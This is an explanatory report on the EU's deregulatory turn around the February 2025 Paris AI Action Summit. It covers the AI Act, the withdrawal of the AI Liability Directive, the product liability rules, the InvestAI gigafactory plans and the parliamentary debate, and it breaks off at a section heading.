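# The EU's deregulatory turn at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

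## EU rules on AI safety and liability before the Paris summit

On 11 February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the European Union would mobilise €200 billion for artificial intelligence and cut red tape. The same evening the Commission published its plans for the year, which included withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to win compensation in court. Critics called this deregulation, the Commission called it simplification, and they disagreed about whether Europe was giving up on regulating AI for safety.

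The Commission is the EU's executive, and with few exceptions only it can propose EU laws. Its proposals go to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend a proposal, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. In Parliament, one committee leads on each proposal, and one member (MEP), the rapporteur, drafts Parliament's position. The Commission may withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that power in 2015, in a case between the Council and the Commission. Cristina Frattone concludes from the ruling, in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), that the Court would likely uphold a withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

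EU laws on AI are either regulations or directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result, and each state must write it into national law ("transpose" it) by a deadline. Both liability laws the Commission proposed in 2022 were directives.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, sets duties according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, distinguishes four levels. The Act bans practices at the highest level, of which there were originally eight, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are those whose use can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that scores exams, decides on credit, assists in robotic surgery or sorts CVs. Their providers, the firms that develop them,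 must manage risks, train on data of adequate quality, keep documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots are subject to transparency duties. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, for which the Act adds no duties.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter because the rest of its scheme is built around particular uses, and these models can serve many. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious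 incidents and protect the models against theft.

These duties were to take effect in stages. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans applied from 2 February 2025. The general-purpose duties were to follow on 2 August 2025, those for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside already regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. When von der Leyen spoke in Paris, the bans had applied for nine days and most of the Act did not yet apply. The EU later postponed the high-risk dates.

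### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for checks and fines but does not compensate injured people. Liability law was meant to do that. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) describes safety and liability as "two sides of the same coin": safety rules reduce the number of accidents, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to follow the rules.

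Under the general law of most member states, a claimant must prove damage, a negligent or intentional wrong by the defendant ("fault"), and a causal link between the two. The Commission argued that AI makes this excessively difficult, and sometimes impossible, because the victim cannot inspect the workings of the system that connects the company's mistake to the loss. The proposal's two remedies changed the rules of evidence but not the substance of national law.

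The first, in Article 3, was disclosure of evidence. Someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could ask the provider or user for the relevant evidence and, if refused, ask a court to order its disclosure, even before suing for damages. The court could do so if the person presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, but it had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed, the court would presume whatever breach of the duty of care the missing evidence was meant to prove. The AI Act gives victims no right to see the records that it requires operators of high-risk systems to keep. The Commission limited the measure to those systems because the Act requires such records only from their operators.

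Article 4 contained the second remedy, a presumption of causality. It helps to picture a chain from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, and from the output to the damage. The court would presume only the first link, and only on conditions:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this sort of damage, so a failure to file paperwork with an authority would not count in a case about physical injury.
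- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved the second link, from output to damage.

If the defendant was the provider of a high-risk system, the fault had to be one of a short list of AI Act breaches, such as poor training data, inadequate provision for human oversight or failure to correct known problems. The defendant could rebut the presumption, or avoid it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it. For other systems, there was no right to disclosure, and the presumption applied only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link.

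One exclusion appeared in recital 15 of the preamble rather than in the articles. The directive did not need to cover damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that tracing such damage to a human act is no harder than if no AI had been involved.

The proposal was cautious. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission put that question off to a review five years after the transposition deadline and chose rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool. It also presented the proposal as good for business. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so cited liability as an external obstacle, and the Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and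 €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. Frattone doubts that companies stood to gain so much, because they would still have needed experts on each country's tort law, which the proposal left unchanged. On this view, victims had more to lose from a withdrawal than businesses did.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022 as the AI Liability Directive, and this one passed. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and its definition of a product now includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, courts can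 order disclosure of evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Much of the procedural help for claimants in the AI Liability Directive therefore has a counterpart in this law.

The difference lies in who can claim, against whom and for what. Only natural persons can sue, mainly against the manufacturer; a company is not liable merely for using a defective system. They can claim only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination is not covered, nor is financial loss that does not follow from one of these harms.

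Manufacturers also have a state-of-the-art defence. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That could matter a good deal for AI systems whose failures surprise even their developers. However, the relevant time includes the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance by being able to update it, so an app's maker cannot rely only on what was known at release. Member states may also drop the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law-firm survey updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that chose to retain it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law left it out.

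The new regime covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The text as first published covered only products marketed after that date, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* added the day itself. Member states have been slow to adopt the national laws needed to apply the directive. In August 2026, Freeman and colleagues counted three that had done so: Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article on the technology site ifun.de, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) on the practitioner's blog digitalhandwerk.rocks. Such delays harm victims because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. Where a state is late, its courts must apply the old law and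 interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

### A rejected job applicant under three sets of rules

Suppose a company runs all the applications for a job through CV-sorting software from an outside vendor. The vendor trained the software on records of past hires, most of them men. The software gives a woman a low score and automatically sends her a rejection.

Without any new EU law, she could sue the employer or the vendor. The EU's equal-treatment directives already help her against the employer, which must prove that there was no discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. But those facts are hard for her to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the directives do not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a refusal to give any information may count against the employer. She has had no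 dealings with the vendor, so she generally has to rely on ordinary fault-based law to sue it. She must prove, without having seen the data or the score, that the vendor was careless with its data, that this carelessness lowered her score, that she was rejected because of the low score, and that her country's law compensates such a loss.

The AI Liability Directive would have changed the rejected applicant's case against the vendor most. Because recruitment software is high-risk, she could have asked the vendor for its training data records and sought a court order if it refused. To get the order, she would have needed facts that made discrimination plausible, such as similar rejections of other well-qualified women. She would then have had to prove that the data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria, which require providers to examine data for bias. If the skewed data was also reasonably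 likely to have affected her score, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the vendor proved otherwise, perhaps by showing that she scored just as low on balanced data. She would still have had to prove that the score led to the rejection, which is easy when the software sends the refusal itself, and that national law recognises her damage. Some countries, including Germany, restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the proposal would not have changed those limits.

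If a recruiter had glanced at the software's ranking before rejecting an applicant, Recital 15 would have put the case outside the proposed directive, even if the recruiter had followed the software every time. Frattone counts this among the proposal's serious loopholes, since people often fail to scrutinise automated recommendations. She thinks courts could have closed it by applying the reasoning of *Schufa Holding*, a Court of Justice ruling on credit scores, and holding that an assessment substantially shaped by AI is no longer a human one. That reading seems reasonable, but an applicant would have had to litigate to establish it.

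A job applicant rejected because of a biased AI ranking cannot claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive for the lost job or the unequal treatment, even if she can prove the bias, because the directive does not cover those harms. She could bring a claim only if the rejection had caused a medically recognised psychological injury, and she would then have to persuade a court that a biased ranking is a defect in the product's *safety*.

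### What scholars found wrong with the proposal

The hiring case shows how much depended on a few vague terms. Frattone argues that the vagueness of "excessively difficult" threatened the aim of harmonisation, and that requiring claimants to show a "plausible" claim before seeing any documents could overwhelm the people disclosure was meant to help.

Mindy Duffourc raises a deeper objection in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. The proposal made causation easier to prove but left fault to 27 national laws, and the fundamental difficulty in AI cases is finding a legally responsible party who did something wrong. Her example is an opaque medical system that harms a patient when it is unclear whether anyone was at fault. Without fault, the presumption of causation never applies. The criticism is weaker for high-risk systems, where the proposal tied the provider's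 fault to specific breaches of the AI Act. But a provider can meet every requirement and still sell a system that injures someone, and only strict liability would cover that case. Duffourc prefers to let national courts adapt their own law before the EU tries again.

Parliament's researchers wanted to go further than the Commission. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, records that their September 2024 study proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and recommended turning it into a regulation on liability for all software. Parliament had suspended work on the file until the AI Act was finished. Its legal affairs committee (JURI) held a hearing on the study on 30 January 2025, twelve days before the Commission announced the withdrawal.

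### Competitiveness and the change of mood

By then, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. He estimated that the EU needed €750–800 billion a year in additional investment and named regulation as one reason why innovative companies failed to grow in Europe, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital markets. On 29 January 2025 the Commission responded with its Competitiveness Compass, a five-year programme that made simplification a general goal and aimed to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. The same document announced plans for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training models, so the Commission was already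 combining AI investment with lighter regulation two weeks before the speech in Paris.

International meetings on AI were also broadening beyond safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and to hold back any model they could not keep below them, but the agenda already included innovation and inclusion alongside safety. France, as host of the third meeting, called it the AI *Action* Summit and gave it five themes, including public-interest AI and the future of work. Safety came under the theme "trust in AI".

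## The Paris summit and the InvestAI pledge, February 2025

### Von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen addressed the closing session on 11 February. In the official text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she called Paris "the third Summit on AI safety in just over one year". She said the first two had laid the groundwork for AI safety and built a consensus that AI would be safe. This one, she said, "is focused on action", and that was exactly what Europe needed.

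She mostly used "action" to mean investment and adoption. She disagreed that Europe was late, saying that the race was "far from over" and that key sectors had only just begun to adopt AI. She said Europe should compete where it was already strong, by applying AI to industry, pooling researchers across borders and using open-source software. She also mentioned that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but drew no conclusion about safety from this.

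Von der Leyen returned to safety later in her speech, in a passage of five sentences. She said that AI had to be safe and needed people's confidence, and that the AI Act served that purpose with one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones. "And safety is in the interest of business," she added. She then made the promise that made the headlines, saying that Europe had to make things easier and "cut red tape", and that it would do so.

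Von der Leyen defended the AI Act and almost immediately promised lighter rules. The two are compatible if by red tape she meant duplicate reports and unclear forms, but not if she meant the testing and documentation that the Act requires for safety. She did not say which. She also did not mention liability, although the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal that evening. In 2022, the Commission had argued for that directive on the same grounds she gave in Paris, that one set of rules is better than 27.

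### Vance, Macron and the summit statement

US Vice President JD Vance spoke the same day and was far blunter. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations, though he allowed that safety concerns would not all disappear. He complained about the burden of two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the General Data Protection Regulation, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

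French President Emmanuel Macron also wanted simpler rules, which he saw as in Europe's interest. On the eve of the summit he announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly private and much of it foreign, including a very large data centre campus backed by the United Arab Emirates. The next day he said that Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world, and promised to follow the example of Notre-Dame cathedral, which France had rebuilt in five years after speeding up the usual procedures. He had also told French regional newspapers that having no rules would be dangerous, but he worried that Europe might give itself too many.

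About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's final statement, as did the EU. It called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and for action on market concentration, energy use and the future of work. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. This was nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint, so the two refusals are weak evidence that the countries were united against regulation.

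The refusal divided opinion in Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said it risked undercutting the country's credibility on safe and ethical AI. Tim Flagg, who led the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the decision. He questioned how the industry could reconcile the statement's environmental aims with its growing need for energy, and hoped for a more pragmatic approach.

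### Safety researchers and their critics

Several prominent researchers thought the summit had failed to address the risks of the most capable models, the task for which governments had created the series. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence begun after the Bletchley summit. He credited the Paris meeting with important discussions of health and the environment, but argued that AI's benefits in those areas would arrive only if governments dealt realistically with the risks, and that leaders had missed the opportunity to do so.

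Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI systems to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. He therefore thought governments had to hurry with safeguards, because they had little time to prepare for misuse, economic disruption and the possibility that authoritarian states would develop such systems first. Von der Leyen started from a similar forecast but concluded that Europe should move faster on AI.

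Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described the neglect of safety as negligence of an unprecedented magnitude. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He said it almost felt as if the organisers were trying to undo Bletchley.

Others considered the change overdue. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who gave one of the opening addresses, had argued days earlier that AI policy should rest on science rather than science fiction, and that talk of utopia or apocalypse distracts from what current systems do. On this view, a summit about hospitals, jobs and access to computing power dealt with AI as it existed. Her argument is a stronger reply to Tegmark's longer-range fears than to Bengio, whose report reviewed published research and covered harms already under way,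 such as fraud and cyberattacks.

The organisers had not dropped safety altogether, since "trust in AI" was one of the five themes. The Commission's notice before the summit, *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend* (2025), gave the aim as a global consensus on an ethical approach to AI "while ensuring that innovation can flourish". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was due to speak on a panel about the codes of practice that would spell out the AI Act's duties. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the final statement contained no thresholds, tests or promises to hold back dangerous models, so the researchers' criticism of the summit holds up well.

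That criticism is weaker when applied to the EU, because the duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk were already law and due to apply six months later, whatever leaders signed in Paris. The European version of the criticism came from journalists in Brussels. In the Eunews article *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, Bortoletto (2025) wrote that the Commission "appeared to align with Washington" and predicted that the leaders' call for action would essentially result in global deregulation. Von der Leyen's tone supports that reading, but her words only partly do, because she defended the most recent of the EU technology laws that Vance attacked.

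### What the €200 billion consisted of

The €200 billion headline figure was a target rather than a budget. Three quarters of it, €150 billion, came from the European AI Champions Initiative, organised by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen launches EU's AI plan with €200 billion in investment* lists Airbus, Siemens, Mercedes and Spotify among the initiative's 60 or so member companies. Private investors had earmarked the money for AI in Europe over five years. Von der Leyen "welcomed" the pledge, but the Commission could not spend the money or make anyone else spend it. The initiative also wanted lighter rules, and in July 2025 dozens of chief executives wrote under its name asking the Commission to pause key duties of the AI Act for two years.

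The EU's own contribution was InvestAI. Von der Leyen said that with it "we can top up by EUR 50 billion". Of this, €20 billion would go into a fund for four AI gigafactories, about €5 billion each. The Commission's announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), did not break down the remaining €30 billion. Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a note by a European digital policy think tank, accurately described the whole sum as an "investment target".

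Even the €20 billion was not all public money. The Commission planned a fund with layers of different risk and return, in which the EU budget would "derisk" the other partners' investment. In a fund of this kind, public money usually takes the first losses. For example, if the EU contributed €20 million to a €100 million fund that lost €15 million, the EU would bear the entire loss. Private investors would lose money only if losses exceeded €20 million. This protection can help a modest public contribution attract a much larger private one, which the Commission calls "mobilising" investment.

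Little of the EU money was new either. The Commission said its initial funding would come from existing programmes, namely Digital Europe, the research programme Horizon Europe and the investment programme InvestEU. Member states could add money from their regional development ("cohesion") funds. The idea of gigafactories came from the Competitiveness Compass. In Paris, von der Leyen added a name, a €20 billion figure and the number of sites.

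She contrasted this with a €10 billion investment in 12 "AI factories", smaller centres attached to public supercomputers. "This is not a promise – it is happening right now," she said. The €10 billion combined EU and national money. By 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers, was giving prospective gigafactory bidders a much lower figure of €2.6 billion for 19 AI factories. The two figures may cover different periods and equipment, but the gap is a reason to treat the larger one with caution.

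### From four gigafactories to seven

The plan grew on paper as its timetable slipped.

| Date | Sites | Headline sum | Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | €20 billion | No date given |
| December 2025 | Up to 5 | €20 billion | Call planned for early 2026 |
| July 2026 | Up to 7 | €30 billion | Bids due 12 November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Up to 7 | €30 billion | Bids due 30 December 2026 for one lot and 4 February 2027 for the other |

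In 2025 the European Commission invited informal expressions of interest in building AI gigafactories and received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The Commission said the response went well beyond its expectations. But the formal call missed its original target of the end of 2025, as TelcoTitans' *EC's AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported. That December the Commission agreed with the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, that the bank would help prospective bidders turn their ideas into "bankable projects", a phrase from an official text that Commersant reprinted as *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*.

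The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that by June 2026 the number of interested companies had fallen from 70 to about 10, and at least two consortia were having second thoughts. The EU could fund only two of the five planned gigafactories before 2028. The article compared the plan with a single €75 billion deal by the Japanese investor SoftBank in France.

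In early 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, which provided the legal basis. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation let public authorities either contribute to the cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy computing time once a site was running. The call for tenders, which opened on 30 July 2026, uses only the second option. Private consortia must finance construction themselves, with part of their future income guaranteed. Compared with the layered fund of 2025, the public should lose less if a site never opens, but it has promised to buy computing time even if it needs little of it.

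Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes plans for four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. Together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power, as Stan reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026). The Commission expects €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors.

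The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, for the first phase, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Spanish news report, puts the ceiling on EU money at €500 million per site in one lot and €1 billion per site in the other. Four sites at the lower ceiling and three at the higher come to €5 billion, the total the EU intends to contribute. The €1 billion is a fifth of that total and one two-hundredth of the €200 billion von der Leyen announced in Paris.

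The deadlines have moved repeatedly. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had postponed the November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks were left and bidders for a contract this large gain nothing by filing early. The longest extension moved the deadline for the first lot to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) states that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. In late November, the organisers moved the deadline for the second lot to 30 December to give bidders more time.

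Serious candidates include a consortium of Spain's government, Catalonia's government, Santander, Telefónica, the construction group ACS and the software company Multiverse Computing. Portugal is preparing a bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told the Portuguese press that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In November, during the bidding, the Commission tightened the requirements by demanding more powerful chips. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) said this would push consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products.

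As of early December 2026, no gigafactory has a contract. The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and for construction to begin that year. When the call opened, the Commission wanted the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The EU pays for computing time only once a site operates, so it may spend little on the flagship project of the Paris speech before then.

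### Doubts about demand

Independent assessments have focused on who would use so much computing power. *The AI Gigafactory*, an Internet Policy Review essay on an expert discussion, reports that none of the experts found an attractive business case, because European industry seemed to have little demand for such infrastructure. Science|Business, a research policy news service, reported that gigafactories would have to fill their capacity with many small and medium-sized projects. They would compete for these with "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, private companies that already rent out AI chips by the hour.

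Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier defended the plan to Techzine, in *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, as a way to provide "sovereign compute", meaning computing power where European law fully protects data and no other country can interfere. That is a real advantage for a hospital or a defence company, but he gave no figures on whether enough such customers exist to fill seven sites.

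*Built for purpose*, a study published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung before the 2026 call, recommended a more practical test. It would judge bids by their projected workloads and firm commitments from users, by how well they fit Europe's existing AI industry, and by what they offer beyond raw computing power. The call partly adopts the first criterion. Bidders must show customer interest, but letters of intent count as well as signed contracts.

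They may also count customers from outside Europe. Open Future points out that the tender allows "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to act as anchor customers, and that the services they run there may be exempt from the gigafactory's overall sovereignty conditions. Bidders who depend on a few large customers must present a plan to diversify. Even so, a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies may need them for revenue.

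The chips will be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain them. Cytera (2026), in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, an article for the think tank CEPA, sees no harm in importing chips and supports wider access to computing power. He warns that if a subsidised site has no paying users, European taxpayers' money would be wasted on American suppliers.

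The EU's Court of Auditors criticised outdated and vague investment targets and weak monitoring of AI spending in a 2024 report, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. That report predates InvestAI but is the nearest thing to an audit of it. The Paris pledge is also vague. Neither von der Leyen's speech nor the Commission's announcement set a date for reaching €200 billion or defined which investments would count towards it, so nobody can show whether Europe has met the target.

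## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, February to October 2025

The Commission announced on 11 February that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. It made the decision five months later and published it in October. News coverage often gave the impression that the withdrawal happened at the Paris summit or straight after it, as in Datta and Hartmann's *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (2025), a report for the news site Euractiv.

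### Listing, decision and publication

The European Commission announced the planned withdrawal in the annexes to its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), where the AI Liability Directive is number 32 of 37 proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months. The Commission gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It used almost the same sentence about next steps in three other entries, on patents, trade in wild animals and plants, and the euro area's seat at the International Monetary Fund. The wording is therefore weak evidence that officials had new liability rules in mind.

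According to the work programme's main text, the Commission published the list in advance so that Parliament and the Council could give their views before it decided. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, called the list an invitation to debate. He said the Commission could be persuaded to keep the directive if the two institutions committed to working on it extensively over the next year.

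The Commission approved the withdrawals on 16 July, and a spokesperson confirmed the decision on 31 July. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October. It includes only 32 of the 37 proposals on the February list. One of the five missing is a 2008 proposal on equal treatment, which the Commission had described in February as blocked and unlikely to progress. Being on the February list did not guarantee withdrawal, so MEPs who wanted to save the liability rules had some reason to try.

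### Whether the proposal was stuck

Šefčovič defended the list by saying that some of the proposals had been stuck for many years and that he seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. The first reason fits the AI Liability Directive poorly. The proposal was less than two and a half years old, and Parliament had deliberately suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished. The Commission itself had sent Parliament and the Council an updated version in July 2024 to match the Act's final wording.

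His doubts about progress in 2025 were better founded. Parliament's running history of the file records only preliminary discussions in the Council, in a working party on civil law, although Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing. In Parliament, Voss, the rapporteur, planned to publish his draft report in June 2025, with a committee vote in January 2026 and a vote of the full Parliament in February. Even on that timetable, Parliament would have had no negotiating position until a year after the Commission's announcement.

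"No foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, because Parliament and the Council had not yet begun to negotiate with each other.

### The dispute in Parliament

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the proposal's most persistent defender. Like Commission President von der Leyen, he belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), so opposition to the withdrawal did not come only from the left. In *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, Kroet of Euronews quotes him calling the withdrawal plan a "strategic mistake". He predicted "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", with 27 national legal systems suffocating European start-ups. He also disputed that the directive would add to the burden of the AI Act, arguing that companies must follow the Act before anything goes wrong, whereas liability rules would matter only once an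 AI system had caused harm.

That distinction is legally correct, but the prospect of paying damages also influences companies before any harm occurs, as the Commission had argued in 2022. Voss argued more convincingly that a company whose systems harmed nobody would have had little to fear from the directive.

His own party was divided. Andreas Schwab, another German EPP member, wanted to focus on the AI Act and reconsider in two years whether separate liability rules were necessary. He spoke on 18 February at a meeting of the internal market committee (IMCO), where the political groups' coordinators nevertheless voted to keep working on the file. Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* also reports remarks that a colleague delivered for Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act.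 Benifei called the Commission's decision disappointing and said that harmonised rules would have given consumers clarity when AI systems caused harm. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the Commission had misunderstood the purpose of its own proposal, which was to protect people and small businesses, not "to bully companies".

The headline of that article overstates the rebellion. The coordinators had agreed to keep working on the directive, but IMCO used that work to reject it. Its rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), had written in a draft opinion in January that adopting the directive at this stage was "premature and unnecessary". On 20 May the committee adopted, by 32 votes to 15, an opinion rejecting the Commission's text outright, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature"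 and "superfluous"*. The committee also asked the legal affairs committee (JURI), which led on the file, to propose rejection.

IMCO's opinion did not bind JURI, which had not voted by the time the Commission made its decision, so nobody can say how the full Parliament would have voted. But a majority of more than two to one in a committee that deals with consumer protection was a serious setback for Voss, and it made it harder for him to argue that the Commission was overriding Parliament's wishes.

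Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, made the fullest case against the withdrawal in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). He says he shares the goal of cutting red tape but doubts the means, and he describes the Commission as "surrendering" rather than simplifying. He argues that a company has less reason to invest if it does not know which of 27 legal frameworks it will face, so the Commission would deter the investment it wanted to attract.

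He also lists harms for which he thinks the AI Act and product liability law are no substitute. Two of his examples are strong. If an AI system damages equipment used only for work, the owner cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, and if a business causes harm by running a non-defective AI system badly, the fault is not in the product. A third example, a manufacturer's failure to instruct users properly, is weaker, because courts applying the Product Liability Directive must consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective.

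Svenja Hahn, a German Liberal on IMCO, backed the Commission, arguing that existing product liability law and national tort law (the general law on compensation for wrongs) gave consumers enough opportunities to claim. Diego Solier, a Spanish ECR member, also backed the Commission. Hahn's point holds for someone injured by a defective robot. It is less convincing for the rejected job applicant discussed earlier, who may have a right under national law to compensation from the software vendor but no practical way to prove her case.

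Voss and Benifei tried to rescue the proposal in a letter to von der Leyen and two commissioners. They suggested putting an updated version into the Commission's digital simplification package, planned for the end of the year, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported in April. They argued that one set of liability rules is simpler than 27. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) adds that they warned of weaker protection for people harmed by AI.

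### Civil society and industry

Consumer organisations had welcomed the proposal in 2022 and wanted to keep it. In the week of 7 April, civil society and consumer groups sent an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, asking the Commission to work on new AI liability rules that would fill the "legal gaps". It makes sense that they asked for more than the old draft, because the 2022 text would have left out many cases.

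Technology companies' representatives in Brussels took the opposite view, saying the revised Product Liability Directive already covered the matter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) Europe, whose members include large American technology firms, welcomed the shelving of the AI Liability Directive and wanted the Commission to go further. Its head, Daniel Friedlaender, told the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, that new digital proposals must be fully justified and not "driven by institutional inertia".

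Product liability law leaves out discrimination and purely financial losses, so the claim that it already covers the matter is only partly true. Parliament's research service had also warned in its September 2024 study that large language models such as ChatGPT might fall outside that law's scope.

Business was less united than the trade association's statement suggests. Otto Lindholm, a partner at the law firm Dottir, told the IAPP that EU digital laws were so numerous and vague that compliance had become too complicated, and that he welcomed simplification. Ani Nozadze, a specialist at the firm Compliance & Risks, argued that removing EU rules can make compliance harder, because member states then regulate the same issue differently. Small firms suffer most because they cannot easily pay for legal advice in several countries. Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, made a commercial case for the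 directive in a June interview with the law firm Simmons & Simmons. He said that Europe's AI might be slower than its rivals', but that trust in it would stimulate demand, and that a clear route to redress was part of that trust.

### Virkkunen's defence

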